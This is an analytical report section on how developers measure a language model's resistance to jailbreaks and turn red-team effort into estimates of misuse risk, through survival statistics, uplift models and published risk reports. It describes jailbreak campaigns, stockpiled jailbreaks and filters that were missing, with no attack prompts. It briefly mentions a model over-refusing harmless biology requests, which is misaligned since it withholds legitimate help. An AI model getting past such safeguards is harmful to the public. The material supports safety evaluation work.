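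Counting only universal jailbreaks can hide partial successes. Suppose an attacker has two methods that each work on 60% of requests. Neither is universal by FAR.AI's definition, but if they fail independently, using both gets answers to 84% of requests. In its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI says it still concentrates on universal jailbreaks because a serious hacking operation needs dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, and finding a new jailbreak for each would take a lot of effort and make the model less useful. This argument is weaker if the attacker needs only one missing answer. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also tracks narrow failures that would enable an important step towards severe harm.

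Anthropic's draft severity scale is one way to record these cases. Anthropic scores a hacking jailbreak on how much it adds to the attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. For ease of obtaining it, a method that takes months of specialist work gets zero and a public one gets the maximum, so a jailbreak's score can rise as soon as somebody publishes it.

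Errors in grading can also hide successes. FAR.AI used a language model to judge whether each answer gave real help, and compared its verdicts with human ones on 600 examples. The grader missed 24% of the jailbreaks that people had identified, and 33% of those in biology. If it missed a third of successes at random, a biological jailbreak that worked every time would appear to work only 67% of the time and would fail the 75% test. The biology sample contained only 60 successful jailbreaks, so the true miss rate could be quite different. Still, grading errors may partly explain why Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so much better in biology than in other subjects.

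Other errors make safeguards look weaker than they are. FAR.AI did not check whether the answers were correct, so some of the jailbreaks it counted may have produced detailed but useless instructions. The researchers cite recent evidence that jailbreaks do little to reduce the abilities of the most capable models, which suggests that developers shouldn't rely on jailbroken models giving useless answers.

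### Jailbreaks that attackers hold back

Some attackers may already have a working jailbreak and choose not to use it. The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that this could lead people to overestimate current safeguards. Using a jailbreak makes it easier for the company to discover and block, and the same jailbreak could be more valuable against a later, more capable model.

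The essay sets out this choice in a simple model. A jailbreak has a half-life of *h* months, meaning that its chance of still working halves every *h* months. AI capability doubles every *τ* months, and each doubling adds as much value to the jailbreak as it has today. Compared with using it now, the expected value of waiting Δ months is

2<sup>−Δ/*h*</sup> × (1 + Δ/*τ*).

The first term falls as the jailbreak ages, and the second rises as models improve. Their product is greatest when Δ = *h*/ln 2 − *τ*, or at once if that is negative. The essay takes *τ* as 4.3 months, based on the research group METR's estimate of how quickly the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling. This gives:

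| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best time to wait | Expected value compared with using it now |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | None | The same |
| 6 months | 4 months | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 13 months | 1.9 times |
| 24 months | 30 months | 3.4 times |

Waiting helps an attacker only if a jailbreak's half-life is longer than about three months. The essay notes that previously unknown software flaws survive for about five years on average before someone discloses them, but jailbreaks may not last nearly as long. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra includes a test of several models against static jailbreaks. On high-risk biology requests, GPT-5.5 resisted 12% of the attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol 6% and GPT-6 Astra 97%. These figures probably exclude the filters that surround each model in normal use. An attacker who had saved such jailbreaks from GPT-5.5 could still have used them against GPT-5.6 Sol,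 but nearly all of them would have failed against GPT-6 Astra. A secret method might last longer, because OpenAI could not train its models against it specifically.

The essay offers no direct evidence that anyone is stockpiling jailbreaks, though its author thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are. If they are, a lack of known attacks is poor evidence that a model is safe. Bounty results would also be less reliable, because participants might keep a method that could be worth more than the reward next year. The number of hours UK AISI's specialists need to break a safeguard should be a less affected measure, since they have no obvious reason to hold back their best methods.

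Some of the most capable attackers may not have tried jailbreaking yet. The essay suggests that people with strong hacking skills have so far ignored it because the models could not do enough for them. A bounty programme would not attract them if they had better uses for their time, so its results could look reassuring until a more useful model gave them a reason to try.

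## What a test at one budget says about a larger one

Suppose red teamers attack a model for 3,000 hours and find no universal jailbreak. The company wants to claim that the model can withstand an attacker with 10,000 hours. The test didn't cover the other 7,000 hours, so the claim depends on an assumption about how the chance of finding a universal jailbreak grows with effort.

### If every hour is equally promising

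The simplest assumption is that each hour of work has the same small chance of producing a break, whoever does the work and however long they have been at it. If breaks come at a rate of *λ* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e<sup>−*λT*</sup>. A high rate would make a clean test very unlikely. The usual cut-off is the rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time. Solving e<sup>−*λT*</sup> = 0.05 gives *λT* = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so the 95% upper limit on the rate is

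*λ* ≤ 3/*T*.

If testers spend 3,000 hours without finding a break, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the break rate at one per 1,000 hours. The test therefore supports the claim that a break takes at least 1,000 hours on average, a third of the time the testers spent.

| Attacker's hours | Highest chance of success the test leaves open |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
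| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% |

The model may be much stronger than this, but the test can't show that. Even a second team with the same 3,000 hours might have a 95% chance of success. To show that a 10,000-hour attacker has at most a 1% chance, the company would need about 3 million hours of testing without a successful attack, or roughly 1,500 years of full-time work by one person.

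### If the number of flaws is limited

Software engineers extrapolate differently, starting from the number of flaws. In *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (2002), Bishop and Bloomfield restate and extend a bound they first published in 1996. They assume that a program starts with *N* flaws, each with its own unknown rate of discovery, and that developers fix whatever the testers find.

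A flaw with rate *λ* has a chance of e<sup>−*λT*</sup> of surviving *T* hours of testing. If it survives, attackers will find it at rate *λ*, so its expected contribution to the later rate of discovery is *λ*e<sup>−*λT*</sup>. An obvious flaw contributes little because the testers will probably remove it. A very obscure one also contributes little, because attackers will rarely find it either. The worst flaw lies between these extremes. The derivative of the contribution is e<sup>−*λT*</sup>(1 − *λT*), which is zero when *λ* = 1/*T*, and the contribution there is 1/(e*T*). For *N* flaws, the total is therefore at most

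*N*/(e*T*), where e is about 2.718.

With ten flaws and 3,000 hours of testing, the bound allows about 0.0012 discoveries an hour, or 1.2 for an attacker with 1,000 hours. For 10,000 hours, the same multiplication gives 12 discoveries, more than the number of flaws. The bound applies to the rate just after testing, so it becomes too pessimistic over a long attack.

For longer attacks, Bishop and Bloomfield calculate the chance of a break directly. The chance that the testers miss a flaw and an attacker finds it in the next *t* hours is e<sup>−*λT*</sup>(1 − e<sup>−*λt*</sup>), which is greatest when *λ* = ln(1 + *t*/*T*)/*t*. After 3,000 hours of testing, the worst cases are:

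| Flaws before testing | Attacker with 1,000 hours | Attacker with 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| A 10% chance of one, otherwise none | 1% | 5% |
| 1 | 11% | 50% |
| 10 | 67% | 99.9% |

The company could therefore make a reassuring claim about the 10,000-hour attacker if it had good reason to believe that the safeguards probably had no flaws to begin with. Nobody has good reason to believe this about a language model's safeguards. It also isn't clear what counts as one flaw. Timm and colleagues calculate that FAR.AI's toolkit can produce more than 100 million distinct candidate jailbreaks, but one fix might stop many of them.

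Bishop and Bloomfield compare their result with a formula by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini that requires no estimate of *N*. The formula initially treats all failure rates as equally likely. A system that has run for *T* hours without failure then has a *T*/(*T* + *t*) chance of surviving another *t* hours. Even by this estimate, which is a best guess rather than a worst case, the model in the example would have only a 23% chance of surviving the 10,000-hour attacker.

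*N*/(e*T*) allows for testers who find and fix breaks, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas the rule of three needs a clean test of a system that doesn't change. But it is a prediction made before testing, averaged over all the ways the test might go, so a clean result doesn't lower it. *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) points out that the bound no longer holds if testers find more flaws than estimated. Slow fixes also raise the bound. If each flaw causes *d* failures before developers correct it, the bound becomes *Nd*/(e*T*), so three failures per flaw would triple it.

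### How an adaptive attacker breaks the assumptions

Both methods treat the attacker as a continuation of the test. A person who learns and makes choices will break most of their assumptions.

| Assumption | Used in | What an adaptive attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Every hour has the same chance of success | Rule of three | Learns from failures, so later hours are more productive |
| Attackers search in the same way as testers | Both | Concentrates on whatever the testers neglected |
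| Fixing one flaw leaves the others as they were | *N*/(e*T*) | Studies the fix for clues to a similar flaw |
| Each flaw works separately | *N*/(e*T*) | Combines weaknesses that are harmless on their own |
| Developers notice and fix any flaw that causes a failure | *N*/(e*T*) | Keeps a working method secret |

Learning matters most when a company adds up the hours of many people, such as the 183 in Anthropic's first bounty programme, who averaged about 16 hours each. Suppose each person's rate of discovery rises in proportion to the hours they have already worked. If nobody succeeded in a test of that kind, the result still could not rule out a 46% chance of success for one person working 100 hours, compared with 10% if the rate were constant. For one person working 1,000 hours, it would put no useful limit on the chance of success.

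Bishop and Bloomfield call their bound worst-case because it assumes the worst possible discovery rate for every flaw, but it doesn't assume the worst possible attacker. Any of the violations in the table can make the real risk higher than the bound.

### Extending a measured curve

If some attacks succeed, testers can measure how success grows with the number of attempts and extend the curve to larger budgets. Researchers often find that the share of harmful requests a model still withstands after *n* attempts at each roughly follows a power law, *C* × *n*<sup>−*α*</sup>. Each tenfold increase in attempts then multiplies that share by the same factor. If *α* is 0.4 and the model withstands 40% of requests after 100 attempts, it will withstand about 16% after 1,000 and 6% after 10,000.

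The chance that a model withstands *n* attempts at a single request should fall exponentially, as (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, where *p* is the chance that any one attempt succeeds. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that the average over many requests falls more slowly because attacks succeed early on the easy ones, leaving harder and harder ones. If enough requests have a tiny chance of success per attempt, the average falls as a power law.

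*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this to predict the results of 1,000 attempts from the results of 100. The researchers ran three automated attacks on two models with 159 harmful requests, and two automated judges marked the answers. Their forecasts of the success rate were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points. A naive method, which assumes that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed, was off by an average of 12.04 points. In one case, the naive forecast was 77%, theirs was 89%, and the actual rate was 93%.

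They also found that which of two attacks works better can change as the attacker gets more attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack was less successful than another at first but had overtaken it by the fifteenth attempt. A company that tests only single attempts may therefore prepare for the wrong attack.

Extending the curve further is riskier. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, made 10,000 attempts per request on two small open models and found that the exponent *α* kept rising with the number of attempts. A power law fitted to the first 100 attempts would therefore make a model look safer at 10,000 than it was. Feng and colleagues' method was off by a factor of about 1.7 on one model and 1.9 on the other in estimating the share of requests withstood. Biroli's formula, which lets the exponent change, was off by a factor of about 1.2. The choice of judge can also affect the level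 of a curve more than the extrapolation does, since one judge marked 4.4% of answers as unsafe and another marked 0.3%.

When every attack in a test fails, there are no successes from which to draw such a curve. But a model that refused a request may still have had a one-in-10,000 chance of answering it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this chance for every query in a small test, take the ten highest values, and fit a line to them that predicts how the highest value will grow in a larger set of queries.

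For example, suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. As powers of ten, these are 10<sup>−6</sup> and 10<sup>−4</sup>, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. The method assumes that it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase in queries. The most dangerous query in 10,000 would then have a chance of about one in 460, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about one in 60, which is far higher than for any query in the original test.

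Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on Claude models, with queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest chance that any one query in a set of 10,000 to 90,000 would get a harmful answer. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some must have been wrong by far more. About a third were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error. Most of these experiments measured the chance of one exact harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other wordings. In a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key piece of information, the researchers correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest chance would exceed one half.

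The forecasts assume that later queries come from the same source as the tested ones, and that attackers don't adapt. These assumptions are reasonable for a program that keeps generating queries from the same instructions, but much less so for a person, who in their thousandth hour will probably be trying ideas that hadn't occurred to them in the first hundred.

### Recording when the first break comes

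A 50% attack success rate doesn't show whether attackers needed one try or ten. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with an approach from medical statistics, used to study how long patients survive. It treats red teaming as a wait for the first jailbreak, with a fixed budget.

Their automated attacker tried to get AI agents to carry out 44 harmful tasks, each worded in four ways. It could try up to ten plans per task, with up to ten exchanges per plan. If all ten plans failed, the researchers recorded only that any success would have come after the tenth plan. Statisticians call such a result censored. It doesn't prove that the agent is secure, because an attacker with a larger budget might still succeed.

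The researchers then plot a discovery curve, which gives the share of tasks broken within one plan, two plans and so on. They add up its values to get a single score, the restricted mean jailbreak discovery. Two models that both end at 50% after ten plans have the same success rate, but their scores can differ. The score is 5 if all the breaks came on the first plan and 0.5 if they all came on the tenth.

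Halving the budget from ten plans to five lowered the average score for completing harmful tasks by only 9.4%. At least for this attacker, the first five plans therefore accounted for most of the score. That gives some reason to expect modest gains from an eleventh plan of the same kind, but the results don't cover budgets above ten.

The same records can also help check whether the success rate is constant, as the rule of three assumes. Talokar and colleagues estimate the hazard, the chance that the next plan succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed. They use it to compare attacks in different languages, but a company could also track how it changes over time. A roughly flat hazard would support a constant rate, while a rising one would suggest that attackers are learning. A red team that never finds a universal jailbreak could record the time to smaller successes, such as the first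 forbidden answer, and see how the hazard for those changes.

### More skill is different from more time

All of these methods extend a test to more hours or attempts by similar attackers. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect of changing the attacker's ability. The attackers were language models whose refusal training had been undone, and the study tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. Each attacker made up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests.

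They measured ability with MMLU-Pro, an exam that covers many academic subjects, and defined the capability gap *δ* as the difference between the two models' scores in log-odds. A score of *x* has log-odds of ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)). Across the targets, their median estimate for the share of requests *s* on which an attacker succeeds was

ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)) = 1.73*δ* − 0.79.

When attacker and target have the same exam score, the predicted success rate is 31%. An attacker that scores 73% has a gap of about +1 over a target that scores 50%, and is predicted to succeed on 72% of requests. If the two models swap roles, the predicted rate is 7% with the same number of attempts, so a company that multiplied a weak team's hours to represent a strong attacker could be wrong by a large factor.

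The exam only roughly measures how strong an attacker or a target is. Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their scores predicted, probably because of heavier safety training, and the researchers left them out of the median. Attackers' success correlated more closely with their scores in social sciences than with their scores in science and engineering, so a red team of chemists may be poor at getting a model to comply even if they know exactly what to ask for.

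Panfilov and colleagues also predict that human red teamers will become less effective as models overtake them. They represent a human as an attacker that scores about 90% on an exam and uses the study's four automated methods. But real specialists can invent new methods and use AI tools, and specialists at UK AISI were still breaking GPT-5.6 in 2026.

Low-budget testing may still help locate the weak points. For Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Timm and colleagues found that the ten combinations of model and subject ranked in nearly the same order of vulnerability under random search as under an expert's attacks, with a rank correlation of 0.93. These results don't show how much an expert's skill would help against the two models that withstood both methods.

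### What a careful report states

A company that makes a claim about a larger budget than it tested should state both budgets, the ratio between them, and the model it used to get from one to the other. The ratio needs a separate figure for each resource, because a small increase in total hours can hide a large increase in something else. For the example at the start of this section, with invented details about the people involved, the entry might be:

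| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tested budget | 3,000 hours by 183 people, about 16 hours each, with no universal jailbreak |
| Claimed budget | 10,000 hours by a team of ten specialists, 1,000 hours each |
| Ratio | 3.3 for total hours, about 60 for hours per person, unknown for skill |
| Model | Constant rate of discovery, no learning, same skill as the testers |
| Result | 95% upper limit on the chance of a break: over 99.9% |

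The entry clearly shows that the test doesn't support the claim. If the company had used a fitted curve instead, the entry would also need to give the curve's past errors over a similar ratio. For example, more than a quarter of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were off by more than a factor of ten.

The company could reduce the claimed budget to what the test can support, which is about ten hours at a 1% chance of success. It could also run the next test with three specialists working for 1,000 hours each. This would take about as many hours as 183 people working for 16 hours each, and would provide much better evidence about attackers who persist.

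## From effort to risk in a safety case against misuse

Suppose testers find that getting past a model's safeguards takes about 100 hours. Whether the company should release the model still depends on how many people would work that long, what they could do once they succeeded, and how much of it they could have done without the model. Clymer and colleagues bring these questions together in their example safety case, which starts with a red-team exercise and ends with an estimate of yearly harm.

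A developer needs this kind of argument only if its model could do serious damage without safeguards. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes "inability" safety cases, in which the developer argues that a model can't give dangerous help, from cases that depend on safeguards. Some leading models now need the second kind. Anthropic judges in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon.

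### From red-team hours to a curve

The developer in the example wants to show that the expected harm from its assistant stays below a threshold *T*, such as a number of deaths or a sum of money per year. Experts on the threat write a set of requests covering the steps of a harmful project. Red teamers try to get the assistant to answer them, and the developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant would be without safeguards). Each red teamer's results form a curve showing how many requests they have fulfilled after each hour of work. The developer adds time for account bans, combines the curves and extends the result beyond the hours tested.

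Clymer and colleagues design the exercise to overestimate how well real attackers would do. Red teamers can start with the easiest requests, whereas a real attacker needs answers in a useful order. Red teamers can also use anything a novice could find or buy, including jailbreaks from black markets. The developer pays contractors a bonus for success, drops those who do much worse than their peers, and avoids hiring anyone who would profit from the model's release.

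### The uplift model

Uplift is how much using the AI model increases an attacker's chance of causing harm. The developer estimates uplift for attackers with different amounts of patience, then multiplies it by the number of attempts and the damage from each success. The calculation needs seven inputs.

| Input | Meaning | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Attempts per year | Expert judgement |
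| *D* | Damage per successful attempt | Expert judgement |
| *f*(*t*) | How attempts are distributed by the time attackers will spend | Expert judgement |
| *p*<sub>none</sub>(*t*) | Chance of success after time *t* with no assistant | Expert judgement |
| *p*<sub>pre</sub>(*t*) | Chance of success after time *t* with an unprotected assistant | Experts, using tests of the model's abilities |
| *Q* | Requests an attacker makes per day with an unprotected assistant | Experts, using the same tests |
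| *E*(*r*) | Time needed to get past the safeguards for *r* requests | Red-team exercise |

The yearly risk in any scenario is

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *p*(*t*) is the success curve for that scenario. The uplift from the protected assistant is *R*<sub>post</sub> − *R*<sub>none</sub>, the risk with the assistant minus the risk without it. (The paper's formula for *R*<sub>none</sub> contains *p*<sub>pre</sub>, evidently a misprint for *p*<sub>none</sub>.)

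The developer works out the success curve for the protected assistant from

*p*<sub>post</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>pre</sub>(*r*/*Q*).

Safeguards delay an attacker's progress without otherwise changing it. An attacker who makes three requests a day needs 90 days to make 270 requests to an unprotected assistant. If getting past the safeguards adds another 90 days, the attacker has the same chance of success after 180 days as they would have after 90 days without safeguards.

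Clymer and colleagues give few figures for the inputs, so the following example uses invented ones. There are 100 attempts a year, each success causes $1 billion of damage, and the safeguards double the time an attacker needs to make the same progress.

| Attacker gives up after | Share of attempts | Chance with no assistant | Chance with unprotected assistant | Chance with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
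| 3 months | 80% | 0 | 0.2% | 0 |
| 6 months | 15% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 12 months | 5% | 0.5% | 5% | 1% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.08 |

Without safeguards, the assistant would add 0.52 successes a year, or $520 million of expected damage. With safeguards, it would add 0.04, or $40 million. If the threshold is $50 million, the developer can release the protected assistant.

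The shape of *E*(*r*) matters as much as its size. In this example, the attacker has to keep working to get past the safeguards throughout the project, but a universal jailbreak that keeps working has to be found only once. If a specialist finds one in seven hours and the project takes 90 eight-hour days, the safeguards add only about 1% to the work, and the risk is almost the same as with an unprotected assistant. Safeguards that universal jailbreaks can bypass therefore protect the public only if few attackers can find one, or if the developer keeps blocking the ones they find.

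The formula can also produce a negative uplift. If getting past the safeguards takes more time than the assistant saves, attackers who keep using it do worse than they would have done alone. A careful developer would count this as zero, because an attacker can stop using the assistant.

### How much depends on the most persistent

In the invented example, the attackers who keep going for a year make 5% of the attempts but account for more than 60% of the uplift. If they made 10% of the attempts, and the least patient group made correspondingly fewer, the uplift would be $65 million and the developer could not release the assistant.

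Two simple curves show how much the assumption about persistence matters. Both are illustrations, not estimates. In the first, the share of attackers still trying after *h* hours is 1/(1 + *h*/20). In the second, it is e<sup>−*h*/20</sup>, which falls faster. Suppose also that the harmful project takes 900 hours of work, not counting any time spent trying to get past the safeguards.

| Hours the safeguards add | Slow curve: still trying after that many hours | Slow curve: fall in the number who finish | Fast curve: still trying after that many hours | Fast curve: fall in the number who finish |
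|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 1% | 61% | 39% |
| 100 | 17% | 10% | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 52% | Practically none | Practically all |

On the slow curve, 83% of attackers would give up before completing 100 hours of extra work, but adding that work to a 900-hour project reduces the number who finish by only 10%. Most of those who give up would never have put in 900 hours anyway, and most of those who would put in 900 would also put in 1,000. On the fast curve, an attacker who is still working is as likely to quit in the thousandth hour as in the first, so every extra hour removes the same share of those who remain.

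The average time attackers spend is a poor guide to this risk. If the 2% of attackers who reach 1,000 hours on the slow curve all stop there, the average attacker works for about 79 hours. On a fast-falling curve with the same average, about three attackers in a million would reach 1,000 hours.

If the assumed budget is too low, the risk estimate can leave out every attacker who would finish the project. With safeguards that add 100 hours, the project takes 1,000 hours in total. A developer who assumes that attackers will spend at most 500 hours will calculate zero risk, while one who assumes 1,000 hours will calculate that 2% of attackers can finish. The red team's measurements are the same in both cases and don't show which budget is right.

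Nobody has data good enough to choose between the curves. A slow curve seems more realistic for mass-casualty attacks, because in a population that mixes curious people with committed ones, the curious will give up first. A developer that can't rule out a slow curve should pay more attention to how many attackers would last for months than to what a typical attacker would do.

### Sharing a break, and repairing it

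The calculation treats attempts as independent, but one attacker can do the work for all the others. Suppose 1,000 people try to get past safeguards that take 1,000 hours to break. On the slow curve, about 20 keep trying that long. If one of them posts a working method online, the 980 who gave up can get through too, as can people who would never have looked for a method themselves.

Clymer and colleagues deal with this by continuing the evaluation after release. The red team keeps trying to find jailbreaks for months, and also looks for them online and on black markets. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access. Clymer and colleagues describe the one-month period as arbitrary.

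Clymer and colleagues use a simulation to test whether responding within a month is fast enough. In it, attackers start at random times and the safeguards suddenly fail completely. Attackers who are partway through a project keep their progress and continue at the faster, unprotected rate. With the example settings, the yearly risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a developer who acts within one month stays below it. The risk takes months to build because the attackers' project is slow. If a universal jailbreak let someone cause great harm in a few days, a month would be far too long, and Clymer and colleagues leave such threats to future work. The simulation also assumes that news of a jailbreak doesn't lead more people to try, which may be optimistic.

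Anthropic pays a bounty of up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, which gives people who find one a reason to report it. The bounty is more than the novice in the safety case could pay, though someone who sold the method to many buyers might still earn more. Each extra buyer makes it more likely that Anthropic will learn of the method.

### A published risk report

The closest real counterpart to the example is the section on known chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026). Anthropic infers the remaining risk from the effort an attacker needs, without calculating a number, and concludes that it is "very low but not negligible".

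The argument depends on how long an attacker needs help. Anthropic expects non-experts to need answers to dozens of queries over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that works briefly is of limited use to them. It earlier predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on one day in every five to ten, or less often. At those rates, someone who needed help on 40 separate days would have to wait 200 to 400 days. An attacker who could ask everything in one sitting would need a jailbreak on only one day. Anthropic says it can't confidently rule this out, but thinks people with months to spend would gain much more from repeated help.

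By February, Anthropic had found no public universal jailbreak since introducing the stronger filters in May 2025. It had learned of private ones through its bounty and outside testers, and fixing them took longer than it had hoped. It judged that attackers were more likely to use a public jailbreak than to find one themselves, buy one, misuse a trusted customer's access or steal the weights.

Anthropic's ability to notice jailbreaks is harder to judge. The company pays outside firms to search for them on the dark web, but acknowledges that finding none could mean the searchers failed to get into the right places. It once described reviewing past conversations as a possible way to measure how often people discover jailbreaks, but has since put less emphasis on this because the results were not actionable enough. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case relies on a continuous estimate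 of risk, and any time lost to blind spots in detection comes out of the month it has to respond.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a more basic problem that Anthropic disclosed later, in its August risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biological filters had not been running on the platforms where contractors rate answers from its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, many without any screening that could have stopped even a low-skilled attacker.

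Anthropic therefore published its February assessment while the gap was open. Anyone using those platforms needed no time to get past the filters, regardless of what the red teams had measured elsewhere. Few of the contractors probably wanted a weapon. But Clymer and colleagues' safety case includes a separate claim that the safeguards will stay in place, which they support mainly with the developer's own commitments. The contractor episode suggests that a developer should support this claim with regular checks of every route to the model.

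### Attackers who switch models

An attacker who finds one assistant too well protected can use another. Clymer and colleagues compare a world with the protected assistant to one in which nobody has an AI assistant. If attackers can already use a weaker model, the comparison should include it.

In the invented example, suppose a freely available model gives attackers a 0.2% chance of success after six months and 0.8% after a year. The expected number of successes without the new assistant then rises from 0.04 to 0.07 a year. The uplift from the new assistant falls from $40 million to $10 million, although the assistant hasn't changed and the public is in more danger. If many developers used this argument, each could truthfully report a small contribution to the risk while the total risk kept rising.

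Anthropic therefore considers in its risk reports both how much its models add to the risk from other companies' systems and how high the risk would be if every developer had similar models and safeguards. In February it judged both risks very low but not negligible. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the use of both measures in the August edition but thought it odd that hacking was not among the main threats covered.

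Switching also limits the credit safeguards deserve. In a trial described in the February report, people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, those with an unprotected Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those with an unprotected Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic protected Sonnet 4 less heavily than Opus 4. If the scores are a fair guide, an attacker who gave up on Opus 4 and got past the lighter safeguards on Sonnet 4 would keep about 45% of Opus 4's benefit over the internet alone. The margins of error were more than ten points either way. Every plan written with Opus 4 also contained critical failures, so a score of 63% doesn't mean a 63% chance of building a weapon.

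### Whether a jailbreak makes the model less able

A jailbroken model may give a worse answer than an unprotected model would. If jailbreaks reliably lowered answer quality, developers could assume that an attacker who got past the safeguards would receive only part of the uplift.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss. Since it is hard to check whether an answer about weapons is correct, they made models refuse harmless questions in mathematics and biology, used eight kinds of jailbreak to get answers anyway, and marked the results. They defined the jailbreak tax as

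(accuracy without the refusals − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ accuracy without the refusals,

counting only the questions that the jailbroken model answered. The worst attacks removed up to 92% of a model's accuracy in mathematics, while others cost almost nothing. A jailbreak's success at getting answers had no clear relation to how good those answers were. Larger versions of Llama 3.1 did not lose less than smaller ones.

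A year later, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about stronger models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. The Anthropic researchers tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models with harmless biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, set to think for as long as possible, lost 7.7%. The strongest attack reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%. It also got 92% to 100% of a set of harmful requests past Anthropic's filters on the three models that had them.

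Several differences between the studies could explain the disagreement. Many of the jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues used disguise the request, and more capable models are better at working out what the request means. The most damaging attacks in the earlier study rewrote the question, which can remove information that no model could recover. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking for each answer and kept the best, as a determined attacker would.

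The studies agree that some jailbreaks barely reduce a model's capabilities. An attacker can choose among the jailbreaks that work, so the loss of capability from the best one matters more than the average loss. Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety cases for leading models not rely on jailbreaks reducing capabilities. Three months before their paper, Anthropic's February report had counted this effect as a further reduction in risk, based on limited testing.

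Zhu and colleagues' evidence is weaker for long projects. In a preliminary test where Opus 4.6 worked as an agent, jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average. Small losses can build up when each step depends on the one before. Suppose a project needs 20 correct answers in a row. An unprotected model that gets each one right 90% of the time has a 12% chance of getting all 20. If a jailbreak reduces the model's accuracy by 2%, that chance falls to 8%, and if it reduces accuracy by 7.7%, the chance falls to about 2%. An attacker who can check answers and ask again would lose much less. Zhu and colleagues also tested only Claude models, and most of their jailbreaks don't get past current filters.

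### Guesses in the calculation

The calculation produces a single figure, but experts have to guess at the number of attempts, the attackers' patience and the damage from a success. Anthropic says in its February report that it is uncertain about attackers' characteristics and skills, and that experts disagree about how much the need for practical know-how limits them. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse. These cases show that some people attempt misuse, but they give at most a lower limit on the number who do.

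Clymer and colleagues largely accept this criticism. They call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and advise caution when a conclusion depends on its details. But they argue that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. Without one, a developer still has to decide whether 100 hours of resistance is enough, but can hide the guesses that went into the decision.

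They also suggest choosing inputs that overstate the risk, but warn that too much caution amounts to "crying wolf" and burdens companies unnecessarily. Excessive caution also burdens users. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to stop it refusing harmless requests.

Some assumptions are hard to make cautious. The formula uses the same number of attempts with and without the assistant, but an assistant that makes a project look feasible could lead more people to attempt it. If the protected assistant raised the number of attempts in the invented example from 100 to 150, the uplift would double to $80 million, even if each attempt were no more likely to succeed.

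Better measurement would help with other inputs. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) urge developers to measure how much a model increases people's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow. Anthropic did this in its two-day planning trial, but did not repeat the trial for Opus 4.6. It saves these expensive trials for less capable models, where the result could determine which safeguards they need. It assumes that its most capable models need the stronger safeguards.

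A developer can compare two sets of safeguards without the most doubtful estimates, which are the number of attackers and the damage per success, although it still has to estimate how patient attackers are. In the invented example, safeguards remove 92% of the uplift whether there are ten attempts a year or 10,000, because the number of attempts multiplies the uplift with safeguards and the uplift without them equally. The damage per success cancels out in the same way.

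Comparing the risk with a fixed threshold does require the number of attempts. The developer can work backwards from the threshold to find how many attempts would reach it. In the example, each attempt adds $400,000 of expected damage, so 125 attempts a year would reach the $50 million threshold. A reviewer who doubts the estimate of 100 can then ask whether there might be as many as 125.

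## Protecting model weights against each level of attacker
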